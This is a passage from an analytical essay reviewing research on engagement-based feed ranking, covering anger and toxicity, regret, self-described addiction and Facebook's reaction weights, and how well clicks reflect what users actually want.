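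Standard deviations make the differences sound larger than they might look on a screen, because they are based here on the spread between people's averages over about ten tweets, which is narrower than the spread between single tweets. Of the political tweets that the algorithm picked, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of those in the chronological feed. For hostility to the other side, the figures were 46 and 38 percent.

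Readers felt happier after the algorithm's tweets, by 0.12 SD, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, on the theory that pleasant feelings bring people back. A rise in all four would be expected if the system selected tweets for strong reactions of any kind.

Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed, so by that measure users prefer the algorithm. But when Milli and colleagues asked users, they preferred the algorithm's tweets only slightly overall, and they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues don't give a separate figure for non-political tweets. Since the political ones did worse, the small overall gain must have come from better non-political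 tweets or from a different mix of political and non-political tweets.

### Sorting by the answers

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 for a "Yes", 0 for "Indifferent" and −1 for a "No", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking.

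The feed based on users' stated preferences was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. It also did no better than the engagement feed at improving how readers felt about their opponents. Tweets from the other side made up 16 percent of political tweets in the engagement feed, compared with 11 percent in the chronological feed. A feed that gave people what they asked for might therefore be calmer but also more of an echo chamber.

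The pool of tweets was too small to settle this. With the overlap, each person had rated about 18 different tweets, so choosing the top ten mostly meant removing the eight they liked least. Engagement ranking had also supplied about half of the pool. People might welcome a civil argument from an opponent, but they could not choose one if the pool contained only insults.

In a further test, the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets that were not hostile to the other side. This did not lower the feed's stated-preference score, because it affected only tweets with equal scores. It greatly reduced hostility and avoided the increase in one-sided content, so some of the echo-chamber effect came from breaking ties at random and not from users' answers.

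The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study captured each feed at a single moment. But the pattern was much the same when the researchers had the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, label which tweets were angry or hostile.

### How anger becomes evidence of interest

Engagement ranking can favour posts that people don't want because the log doesn't distinguish angry replies from delighted ones. Suppose X is choosing between two posts to show a nurse. One is a friend's photograph of a new kitchen, with a 10 percent chance of a like and little chance of any other response. The other is a stranger's post sneering at nurses, with a 1 percent chance of a like and a 4 percent chance of a reply, almost certainly an angry one. Under the weights X published in August 2026, a like counts for 0.5 and a reply for about 5, so the photograph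 scores 0.05 and the stranger's post scores 0.205. If she replies, the log has another example of a nurse responding to such a post, which raises the next predicted chance of a reply.

The formula contains a possible correction. In August it gave a predicted "not interested" a weight of −43.2, so the sneer would lose its lead if the model predicted just a 0.36 percent chance that she would press that button. But the model can learn this only from people who press the button, and someone busy typing an angry reply may not press it.

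The Twitter audit shows that the algorithm picked angrier tweets, but not that angry responses trained it to do so. A more direct test is to remove the hostile posts and see whether engagement falls.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, ran an experiment with a browser extension that 742 people installed. The extension recorded everyone's activity for two weeks, then began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group, without telling them. A machine-learning model scored each post and comment by the share of people likely to find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make them leave a discussion, and the extension hid anything that scored above 0.3. Over six weeks it hid about 7 percent of what the group would have seen, which lowered the average toxicity of what they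 did see by 73 percent.

An index of engagement across the three sites fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 percent, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or 7 percent. The drop on Twitter was too small to distinguish from chance. People saw 27 percent fewer ads on Facebook. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites such as Reddit, which offset much of the lost time.

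The kind of engagement that fell supports the account of the angry nurse, at least in part. People opened comment sections 24 percent less often on Facebook and 13 percent less often on Twitter. Visible actions such as likes and reposts showed no consistent change. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people will read a toxic post but not want to react to it in public, because a like may be taken as an endorsement. If so, a feed that gives heavy weight to private signals such as clicks and time spent would favour hostility more than one that relies on likes.

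Another experiment, on X, moved posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. The Decoder reports that participants who saw fewer of these posts spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes, so the difference between public and private signals may not hold everywhere. More exposure to these posts was associated with more anger and sadness.

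### Whether people are better off without the hostility

If use measures value, the people with the cleaner feeds were worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that they could also have been better off, because someone may dislike coming across toxic posts and still be unable to resist reading the comments. For that person, more toxicity means more engagement and a worse experience.

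To check, they ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Some saw more toxic posts than others, and everyone could open the comments, though they earned nothing for doing so. Those who saw more toxicity were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18 percent. The researchers then asked how much money people would want to read similar posts in a future task. People should want more money to read posts they find unpleasant.

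People's responses depended on the kind of toxicity. They seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. They asked for no more money to read a post with swearing than a cleaner version, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining. Promoting both kinds of post for the clicks they attract would be a mistake for the hateful ones, but perhaps not for those with swearing.

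The browser experiment found no significant effect on well-being or on what people would pay to keep the extension for another month. Only about half of the participants answered those questions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. In the abstract of the January 2025 version, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues wrote that engagement and welfare "are not necessarily aligned". They removed this from the abstract in their May 2026 revision but kept the finding about curiosity. There is good evidence that toxicity raises engagement, but little evidence that it makes people worse off.

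Some people do want hostile posts. Kalra studied posts in India that a Google language tool scored as toxic, many of them aimed at Muslims. The random feed cut the number of these posts that users viewed by 27 percent. Among the users who had seen the most beforehand, the number fell by 49 percent, from 38 a month. But when users did see a toxic post, they were 18 percent more likely to share it than before. Kalra interprets this as a sign that users have fixed tastes and seek out what the feed no longer shows them.

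Sharing a post takes more intention than lingering over one, so this is some of the best evidence that part of the demand for hostility is real. But sharing still isn't a considered judgement, since people can share in anger, and the study did not ask them whether they were glad they had shared.

In both experiments, people's behaviour changed when they saw less toxic content, but much less than proportionally. In the browser study, hiding toxic content cut exposure by 73 percent and made users' own posts and comments less toxic, by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter. That is a reduction of 0.3 to 0.4 percent for each 1 percent cut in exposure. Kalra estimates from a model that 1 percent less exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16 percent. These estimates are closer than the researchers' descriptions suggest, since those who ran the browser study call toxicity contagious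 and Kalra calls behaviour largely "immalleable". The studies also measured different behaviour in different countries.

### The bedtime reminder

After the extension had hidden toxic posts for six weeks, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube were still selecting as much toxic content for the treated group as for everyone else. Participants also used the sites on their phones, where the extension hid nothing, and this may have kept their feeds from changing. On a large Chinese short-video platform, a much smaller change seems to have altered the feed for weeks.

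In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign the platform ran in spring 2022 to discourage late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The platform kept its usual engagement ranking, but for a randomly chosen tenth of its users it added a bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once a reminder had appeared, so nobody got more than one boosted video.

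During the campaign, use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75 percent higher in the treated group than in the comparison group, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Eight weeks after the boost ended, night-time use was still 3.6 percent higher.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed that some viewers liked celebrity videos more than the system had predicted. Because its predictions were low, the system had rarely shown them these videos and had little data to correct the error. After the campaign, the feed devoted a larger share to celebrity entertainment and to subjects that tend to appear alongside it, such as games, anime and sport, and a smaller share to books, cars and news. Watching a reminder to the end could mean that a viewer agreed it was bedtime, but the system could only record the view as interest in the video.

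The authors describe the result as a better match between viewers and videos, which is a revealed-preference interpretation. They acknowledge that they didn't measure welfare. The viewers were watching in the early hours of the morning, when reflective and impulsive preferences are especially likely to differ.

Their explanation also leaves some questions open. Only about 18 percent of the treated group received a reminder, so it would have to have raised night-time use by 93 percent among those who saw one because of the boost, which is a large effect for a single clip of under thirty seconds. The share of games in the feed rose more than the share of celebrity entertainment, the category the campaign had promoted. People may simply watch more games late at night, in which case staying on longer would change the mix by itself. Habit could then explain some of the persistence, although the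 authors argue that habit would have repeated people's old viewing patterns instead of changing them. Whatever the mechanism, the platform pursued a goal that many people would endorse and increased the behaviour it had tried to reduce.

### Learning from choices made in a hurry

If impulsive behaviour is the problem, a system trained on hasty choices should make larger errors than one trained on careful choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (*Automating Automaticity*, 2023) tested this with a bias that many people would disown, the tendency to favour members of their own group.

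In the first laboratory experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of 42. Each film appeared with the name of a stranger who recommended it. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the same film might come with a name that suggested a white man or one that suggested a Black woman. They also varied the time pressure. In the rushed version, participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while in the unrushed version they had fifteen minutes and a clock that moved in minutes.

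People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name of the person recommending it suggested someone of their own race and gender. People in a hurry were 3.1 points more likely to. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same new users. The algorithm trained on rushed choices placed films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unrushed choices placed them about one place higher.

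A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. The algorithm trained on rushed choices was again more biased, at 3.3 places compared with 1.9. But the choices showed no significant favouritism at either speed, and the estimate was slightly smaller for the rushed group. Agan and colleagues argue that an algorithm can make a faint bias visible because it averages out the other reasons for people's choices. This explains how a bias could appear in the rankings, but not why it would be larger for the algorithm trained on rushed choices, which showed, if anything, less bias. The first experiment supports their theory better.

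They also looked for the pattern on Facebook. Over video calls, 662 American users shared their screens while an assistant noted the first 60 posts in their News Feed and the apparent race of each person who posted. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post, from 1 to 7. Among posts that users wanted equally, Facebook ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. The researchers found a similar gap among 200 users in India, where Facebook ranked posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher than others.

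For some of the Americans, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had liked, reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 44.7 percent of the ten posts that users most wanted to see and 59.9 percent of the ten they had responded to. The first ten posts that Facebook showed them fell in between, at 50.5 percent.

The researchers detected no bias of this kind in Facebook's friend suggestions (People You May Know). This fits the theory, because users say they think harder about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to respond to. But the feed and the friend suggestions differ in many other ways, and the researchers couldn't inspect either algorithm.

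These findings conflict with the Twitter audit on whether following people's stated preferences exposes them to more posts from other groups. It would have brought Facebook users more posts from friends of another race or religion, but it brought Twitter users fewer posts from political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be a deliberate choice, while favouring one's race is more often a reflex that people would rather not have. If so, following stated preferences would reduce racial favouritism and strengthen political favouritism.

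### Whether the answers are more reliable than the clicks

When people say which tweets they want, they may be describing an ideal, as when someone says they will watch only documentaries. The gap between the ranking and their answers would then reflect how they like to think of themselves, and their clicks would be a more accurate record of what they want.

The Twitter audit protects against part of this by showing tweets from both feeds in random order, so a general habit of playing down one's interest in politics would have lowered the scores of both. But the algorithm's political tweets were angrier, and Milli and colleagues can't rule out that people are especially reluctant to admit they enjoy anger, which would still bias the comparison against the algorithm.

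Participants openly rejected tweets from the other side and kept tweets that attacked their opponents. Someone trying to appear fair-minded would have done the reverse, which makes it less likely that participants chose their answers to look good, although committed partisans may think that rejecting an opponent looks good. Tiredness is a smaller worry, because people who clicked through the last few tweets without thinking would have blurred the differences between the feeds but had no reason to favour one of them.

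The same objection applies more strongly to the study by Agan and colleagues, since few people will admit to racial favouritism. They replied that participants didn't know the study was about race. When they asked 50 people to guess its purpose, nobody mentioned race. To hide a bias, a participant would also have had to keep track of their ratings for each group over dozens of posts.

This is fairly persuasive, but another of their replies is weaker. They argue that self-image should have distorted people's answers about friend suggestions as much as their answers about posts, yet no bias appeared in the friend suggestion system. However, the researchers asked how much people wanted to see each post but how familiar they were with each suggested friend, and few people would feel a need to distort their answer about familiarity.

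Self-image also influences engagement, because likes, replies and reposts are public and people choose them partly for how they will look. Signals that other users can't see, such as opening a comment section or pausing on a post, don't have this problem, but they also rose most clearly with hostile content in the browser experiment. A company that wants to avoid responses given for show would therefore have to rely more on unthinking behavior.

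Self-image is also a poor explanation for the audit's overall result. Many of the tweets had nothing to do with politics, and few people would be embarrassed to say they like football scores or pictures of dogs. If the algorithm had been much better at finding such tweets, participants' overall preference for its choices would probably have been larger than 0.06 SD.

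## Surveys and diaries of regret

Someone can want to watch every clip they see and still wish an hour later that they had stopped after the third. Questions about single posts, like those in the Twitter audit, don't measure this because the complaint is about the whole session. Researchers usually study it by asking about regret, the judgement that one would have been better off doing something else.

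### How researchers measure regret

The cheapest method is a one-off survey. Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner (2022), for example, asked people why they felt they shouldn't have used their phones and what they would rather have done. Surveys can reach many people and are useful for learning which alternatives they have in mind. But the answers rely on memory, and people probably remember their worst evenings better than ordinary ones.

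Diaries rely less on memory than surveys do. For *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram* (2025), college students predicted each morning how much they would use their phones that day, then compared the prediction with the actual figure at night. Recording the prediction in the morning keeps the day's events from influencing it, but the daily total includes maps and messages as well as TikTok.

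Other researchers ask people about single sessions. A phone can prompt its owner for a rating as soon as they close an app, while the experience is fresh. But people who expect the prompt may behave differently, and they can't yet know how tired they will be tomorrow. The phone can instead log sessions during the day and collect ratings in the evening. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used evening ratings because regret involves comparing alternatives, which takes some thought.

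Donated viewing histories cover much longer periods. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) describes how researchers invited 1,590 survey participants to request their data from TikTok and share it. TikTok supplies the last 180 days, but each entry contains only a video's address and the time the person started watching. Researchers have to infer the viewing time from the gap before the next video, so they can't tell how long someone watched the last one in a session. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study that paid $15 for each history, had the same problem and also lost any videos that had since been deleted or made private. A history doesn't record whether the person regretted watching a video, so researchers have to ask them, and it doesn't show whether the video came from a recommendation or a search.

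### Staying longer than intended

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 Android users for a week. The participants were 18 to 33 years old, mostly undergraduates at one university, and used social media for at least about an hour a day. An app logged their phone use, and a smartwatch recorded heart rate, skin temperature and movement. Each time they left one of 12 monitored apps, they received a prompt to rate the session from 1 to 7 for regret and meaningfulness. They also rated how long they had stayed compared with what they had intended, from "much less" (1) to "much more" (7).

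The researchers had regret ratings for 1,445 sessions. The average was 3.46, a little below the middle of the scale. YouTube (3.80) and TikTok (3.61) had the highest averages, and X (2.53) and LinkedIn (1.70) had the lowest. Half of the sessions were on Instagram, and the six least-used apps, including TikTok, X and LinkedIn, had only about 266 between them, so the order of the apps could easily change in a larger study.

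The main result is the contrast between how long people stayed and how far they overran.

| | Session length | Staying longer than intended |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with regret | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Share of variation in regret it accounts for | 4% | 23% |
| Coefficient in a model of its own | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Coefficient with both in the model | 0.18 | 0.72 |

Session length added little information about regret once the researchers knew how far a session had overrun. If all three measures followed bell curves, the correlations would imply that a session longer than the median had a 56 percent chance of above-median regret, only slightly above the 50 percent expected by chance. For a session with an above-median overrun, the chance would be 66 percent.

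Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers measured overrun and session length. People reported the overrun afterwards, in the same short survey as their regret, so someone annoyed with themselves could easily give a high answer to both questions. The phone recorded length automatically and ended a session whenever the person switched apps, so an hour of switching between Instagram and YouTube would count as several short sessions. This probably weakened the correlation between length and regret. One participant also supplied 17 percent of the sessions.

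Guo and colleagues asked 17 American Android users why they were opening an app before they used it, so that participants would not have to reconstruct their intentions later. Over a week in the summer of 2024, the researchers sampled 3,946 app sessions and took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, participants reviewed the screenshots and rated their regret for each session from 1 to 7. The researchers then used the AI model GPT-4o to sort 34,313 social media screenshots by activity. Its labels matched those of human coders on about 79 percent of a test set.

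People's regret averaged 2.87 when they opened a social media app to communicate and did nothing else, and 3.02 when they also did other things. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. Ahmed and colleagues overstate the finding by citing it as evidence that regret is highest when people depart from their goal. Regret averaged 3.95 when people opened an app to browse social media, so they regretted browsing they had intended more than browsing they had drifted into.

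The two studies may still be compatible, because Guo and colleagues asked what people meant to do but not for how long. Someone who opens Instagram to browse for five minutes and browses for forty has done the intended activity, but for longer than intended. Session length also predicted regret in Guo and colleagues' statistical model, even after the model accounted for purpose and activity.

### What a feed can learn from duration

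Two 40-minute sessions of short videos look the same in a feed's data, even if one person had set aside an hour to unwind and the other had meant to look for five minutes before bed. If Ahmed and colleagues are right, the sessions differ mostly in what each person had planned, which neither entered in the app.

A feed that rewards long sessions would therefore slightly favour sessions that users regret. Penalising long sessions would also discourage an hour-long session that the user had planned, much as it would have counted against SwitchTube's Focus mode.

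Ahmed and colleagues tested whether other data could replace the missing plan. Before each session, their model predicted whether the person would regret it more than their own median session. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen regretted session above a randomly chosen other session, so guessing would score 0.5. When the model had already learned from a person's other sessions, it scored 0.732 using phone data, and adding smartwatch data raised this only to 0.740. For someone new, it scored 0.536 using phone data.

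Even the higher scores may overstate how well the model predicts. The researchers divided each person's sessions at random between training and testing, and the model relied heavily on facts about the whole day, such as screen time the day before. It could have learned from the training sessions that a particular day was bad, then applied this to test sessions from the same day.

A platform has richer records than these researchers, whose app collected nothing about what people watched. It might well do better, but it would need to know which past sessions people regretted, and users seldom volunteer complaints. On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, about 29 percent of users gave negative feedback on at least one video in a month, according to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025). The median user in the final sample watched 4,623 videos in that time. Even this feedback is about particular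 videos, not about having watched too many.

A platform also could not solve the problem by identifying regretful users and giving their watch time less weight. In the 2026 study, stable differences between people accounted for only about 20 percent of the variation in regret. The rest was variation between sessions by the same person, including any noise in the ratings.

### Recommended, followed and searched-for content

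Regret also seems to depend on how people come across what they watch. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Reflect, not Regret*, studied 29 Android users of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the Korean messaging app KakaoTalk. They combined a week of logs of individual feature use with survey prompts and interviews.

Recommendations were only one source of regret. People also habitually checked posts from accounts they followed, though they soon ran out of rewarding ones. Suggested posts distracted them when shown next to a feature they were using on purpose, such as Instagram's search. Short recommended videos kept them watching for "just a bit more", which is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

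Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) is better known, but it concerns regret over particular videos rather than over time spent watching. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report videos they regretted watching. It deliberately left "regret" undefined. The reports included election conspiracy theories, misinformation about Covid-19 and a sexualised parody of *Toy Story*. A volunteer could report such a video after ten seconds and then close the site, so a report is not evidence of overuse. The method could also miss overuse, because someone who lost three hours to pleasant cooking videos would have had nothing obvious to report.

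Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. This is reasonable evidence that the videos recommended to these volunteers were more often objectionable than the ones they searched for. The project also found that 71 percent of reports concerned recommended videos, but that figure means little by itself. Mozilla cites a YouTube executive's 2018 statement that recommendations drive at least 70 percent of viewing time, so we would expect a similar share of reports even if recommended videos were no worse than others. The volunteers had also joined a campaign critical of YouTube, and according to Mozilla, only 1,662 of the 37,380 who installed the extension filed a report.

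Guo and colleagues come closer to measuring regret about overuse. Their participants most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended content or on reading comments. They felt less regret about viewing content from accounts they followed, and even less about searching and messaging. Instagram sessions tended to begin with messages and followed accounts, then move towards recommended posts after about a minute. On TikTok, people mostly watched recommended content from the start.

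The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people regret a recommended TikTok video more than one they searched for. People are also more likely to search when they have something in mind, and to scroll when they are bored or avoiding work. The share of recommended content still predicted regret after controlling for people's stated reasons for opening the app, but the study didn't assign anyone to search or scroll. The SwitchTube experiment did assign people to different versions of an app, and their greater satisfaction with Focus makes it more plausible that recommendations themselves cause some of the regret, although the recommendations in Explore were unusually poor.

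### Whether regret shows what people wanted

Hindsight is one reason for doubt. A person who watches videos until midnight and then sleeps badly may regret the choice the next morning, even if it was reasonable at the time. Psychologists call this outcome regret, which is about how things turned out, and distinguish it from process regret, which is about having decided badly. Process regret is better evidence that someone acted against their own judgement, but both studies of logged sessions used a single question that mixes the two.

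However, hindsight can't explain regret that begins during the session. One student told Ahmed and colleagues, "I had that awareness, but I didn't do anything about it". Others said that when they opened an app to avoid a task, they felt regret from the start. Some noticed only afterwards that two hours had gone, so their regret does depend on looking back, but they would presumably have wanted to know at the time how long they had been watching.

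The answers also depend on when people are asked. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that people regret what they did more than what they failed to do in the short term, but that this reverses in the long term. Evening ratings may therefore overstate how much people will eventually mind an hour of scrolling. They may also understate it, if people later regret not using the time for something else, such as learning a language.

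People may also forget how much they enjoyed a session. The 2026 data showed no sign of this within the first hour, as the delay before answering had almost no correlation with regret (−0.01), but forgetting could still affect evening ratings. More fundamentally, neither study asked people to rate their enjoyment. Ahmed and colleagues did ask how meaningful each session was, and the correlation with regret was only −0.18, so a session can evidently be both meaningful and regretted. Subtracting regret from a feed's score without adding enjoyment would ignore much of the benefit of a session.

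Some regret may be guilt that people have learned from public debate. *Addressing problematic smartphone use with a personalized, goal-based approach* (2021) argues that media stories have shaped how people think about overuse, and that these negative views can lead to guilt and shame. Hiniker, Hong and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *MyTime* that people hear about both "distracted addicts" and "out-of-touch luddites", so they can worry about using their phones too much and also too little. LinkedIn's very low regret score could partly reflect its respectable association with work.

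Learned guilt would raise the average level of regret, but it doesn't easily explain why the same person regrets one Instagram session and not the next. It could explain that difference if the person felt more ashamed of some kinds of use than others, which is possible for recommended videos but less likely for five extra minutes of the same feed.

### Habit and self-described addiction

Psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue that many people mistake a habit for an addiction. They surveyed 380 American Instagram users, according to a press release on their paper, Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025). Eighteen percent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5 percent agreed substantially, but only 2 percent had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. They also searched three years of American news coverage and found 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction"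 and 50 that mentioned "social media habit".

In an experiment with 824 Instagram users, researchers prompted some to think of their use as an addiction. These people felt less in control of their use and blamed both themselves and the platform more. The comparison group answered the same questions without reflecting first, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025). The effect could therefore come partly from reflecting on their use at all, and a group that reflected on its "habit" would have been a better comparison. Still, if a few minutes of reflection can change how people judge their own control, their answers about regret may be similarly easy to influence.

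The 2 percent figure is uncertain because it represents only about eight people and depends on the sample and the threshold. In *Hooked on virtual social life* (2021), 5 percent of participants passed the cut-off on the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, a standard questionnaire. Gunschera and colleagues (2026) warn that questionnaires of this kind, modelled on the symptoms of substance addiction, can make normal behaviour look like an illness, so both figures may be too high.

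Anderson and Wood's participants had an average age of 44. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, wanted the study repeated with people aged 12 to 30, who tend to use such platforms most. Another commentator, Esther Rincón, said that clinicians do see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious impairment, but not for the vast majority of users.

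Both sides could accept this and still disagree about how much use is unwanted. Anderson and Wood's findings are evidence against treating "I'm addicted" as a diagnosis. But a habit can keep someone watching longer than they planned without causing withdrawal or cravings, so the findings don't cast doubt on people who say they meant to watch for ten minutes and stayed for an hour.

### Regretted or merely unproductive

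Lost productivity does not seem to fully explain why people regret using social media. If it did, they should regret all idle use about equally, but participants in the screenshot study regretted sessions they had opened for entertainment less than those they had opened to browse social media, and about as much as those they had opened to find information. One participant said that going on Facebook as a deliberate break was less regrettable than going there to avoid a task. When Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner asked people what they would rather have done, they tended to name leisure, such as rest or time outdoors, more than work.

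Regret may depend on whether a session displaces something the person values more. Ahmed and colleagues found that regret was about 0.3 points higher at night, after adjusting for session length, and suggest that this is because the sessions competed with sleep. However, they counted everything from midnight to 10 a.m. as night, so some of these sessions probably took place after people had woken up. Regret also seemed higher when people had just left a productivity app, but the interval for that estimate, from −0.09 to 0.42, includes zero.

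In a better study, researchers would ask people, before they open an app, what they mean to do and for how long. Guo and colleagues asked about the purpose in advance but not the time, while Ahmed and colleagues asked about the time but only afterwards. The researchers would then ask separately about enjoyment, regret and what the person would have done instead. A session would count as merely unproductive if the person enjoyed it, kept roughly to the planned length and would happily repeat it. A regretted session would typically overrun, and the person could name something they would have preferred and could have done at the time. The most convincing evidence would be the person setting a limit on the app the next day without anyone suggesting it.

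## Usage logs, company documents and court findings

Studies of regret cover a few dozen or a few hundred people at a time, but a platform logs the activity of all its users. If compulsive use produced a distinctive pattern in those logs, a company could identify that use and give it less weight without asking users anything.

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, searched two public datasets for such a trace. One holds 1,019,568 records from 10,000 volunteers on a mobile short-video platform. The other covers 1,411 Kuaishou users and 3,327 videos, nearly all of which appeared in nearly every user's feed. The researchers counted a new session whenever more than an hour passed between two videos.

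They adapted Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, with its stock of past consumption. For each video in a session, they fitted this equation:

utility = aC − ½bC² + wCT

Here C is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and T is the stock of earlier watching in the same session. The number a is the benefit of starting to watch, b is how quickly that benefit wears off, and w is how much earlier watching adds to the benefit of watching now. Xu and colleagues call a user addicted if w is positive.

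On average, w was positive in both datasets. The researchers describe utility as rising during a session, peaking, and then falling as the viewer tires. They estimate that it rises for 6.7 minutes in the first dataset and 4.9 minutes on Kuaishou. The same analysis found almost no addictive pattern in records from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. On a service that mixes formats, utility rose for about 30 seconds for text and two to three minutes for video.

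### What the logs leave out

Xu and colleagues calculated "utility" by adding the predicted probability of a click to the share of the video that the person watched, so it measures engagement rather than how much anyone valued a video. A positive w means that each extra second of watching goes with a larger rise in this score once a session is under way. That would happen if people were losing control, if the recommendations had adapted to their mood, or if the feed served shorter videos later in the session, since each second is then a larger share of the video.

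Even a true rise in enjoyment would not indicate compulsion. The third episode of a good series is often more rewarding than the first because the viewer has seen the first two. In Allcott and colleagues' terms, w is at most a sign of habit formation over a few minutes. It carries no information about self-control, because the data do not record what the person had planned.

The method adds to the doubt. In the main analysis, each step along the sequence cuts a video's weight in the stock tenfold. A single video therefore supplies about 90 percent of the stock, so it hardly measures accumulated watching. The 6.7 minutes come from the ratio a/b. In the equation, this ratio is the point where watching more of one video stops adding utility, so it isn't clearly the length of a phase in a session. The Taobao records cover ads shown and clicked, and people generally go to a shop for something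 and leave once they have found it.

Xu and colleagues also report that young users are more prone to addiction than older ones. But their percentages for the three age groups (35.9, 34.1 and 30.0) add up to 100, so they seem to be each group's share of the addicted users. Calculating the risk within each group would also require the number of people of that age in the data.

Finally, the researchers trained a language model to imitate the users and showed it a more varied mix of less popular videos. The supposed addictive phase shrank from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w turned negative. They take this as evidence that variety reduces addiction, but the same result could occur if the simulated viewers liked the new videos less. They add that a platform could use the same model to keep adults watching for longer without tiring them.

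Logs could be more informative if they recorded people's attempts to stop. If someone trying to cut back set the app's own timer and kept overriding it, or deleted the app and reinstalled it two days later, the company would have a record of both the intention and the lapse. It would still have no record of people who decided to cut back but never set a timer or deleted the app.

### Facebook's weights for comments and reactions

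Besides keeping usage logs, companies survey users and run experiments. Their staff argue about the results, and some of those arguments have become public. The best known is about the emoji reactions that Facebook added to its like button in 2016.

In 2017 Facebook began counting every reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported this in the Washington Post in October 2021, using internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had disclosed to American regulators. In January 2018 the company rebuilt its ranking around "meaningful social interactions". According to Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal, a like was then worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text five, and a substantial comment 30. These points were further multiplied depending on how the two people interacting were connected.

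Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users, who would see more from friends and family and watch less passively. He expected them to spend less time on the site. The reasoning resembles YouTube's when it moved from clicks to watch time. A comment takes more effort than a like, so it looks like better evidence that a post mattered to someone.

However, anger also prompts people to write comments. Suppose a friend's holiday photograph has a 10 percent chance of getting a like, while a post about a local quarrel has a 3 percent chance of getting an angry face and a 1 percent chance of getting a substantial comment. Under the 2018 point values, the photograph scores 0.10 and the post about the quarrel scores 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45.

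Early on, a Facebook employee warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2018 the company cut the weight of every reaction to that of four likes. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of reactions again in 2020, to one and a half likes. In September of that year it reduced the weight of the angry face to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

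After that last change, the Post reported, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active on Facebook as before. In the browser experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, by contrast, hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook by 9 percent. The results may differ because Facebook's change probably affected the ranking of far fewer posts than the extension hid. People clicked the angry face only about 429 million times a week, against 63 billion likes. Angry comments also still counted in a post's favour, so the quarrel in the example would still score 0.30.

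Facebook told the Post that it tries to identify content that gives people bad experiences and shows less of it, including posts that attract a disproportionate amount of anger. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company has a team to deal with this.

Facebook decided that the angry reaction, which it had counted heavily in a post's favour, was poor evidence of what people wanted from their feed. But the evidence of harm mostly concerned the accuracy and civility of the posts. It doesn't establish how many people who clicked the angry face wished they had never seen the post, let alone that they were using Facebook compulsively.

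### Meta's research on teenagers

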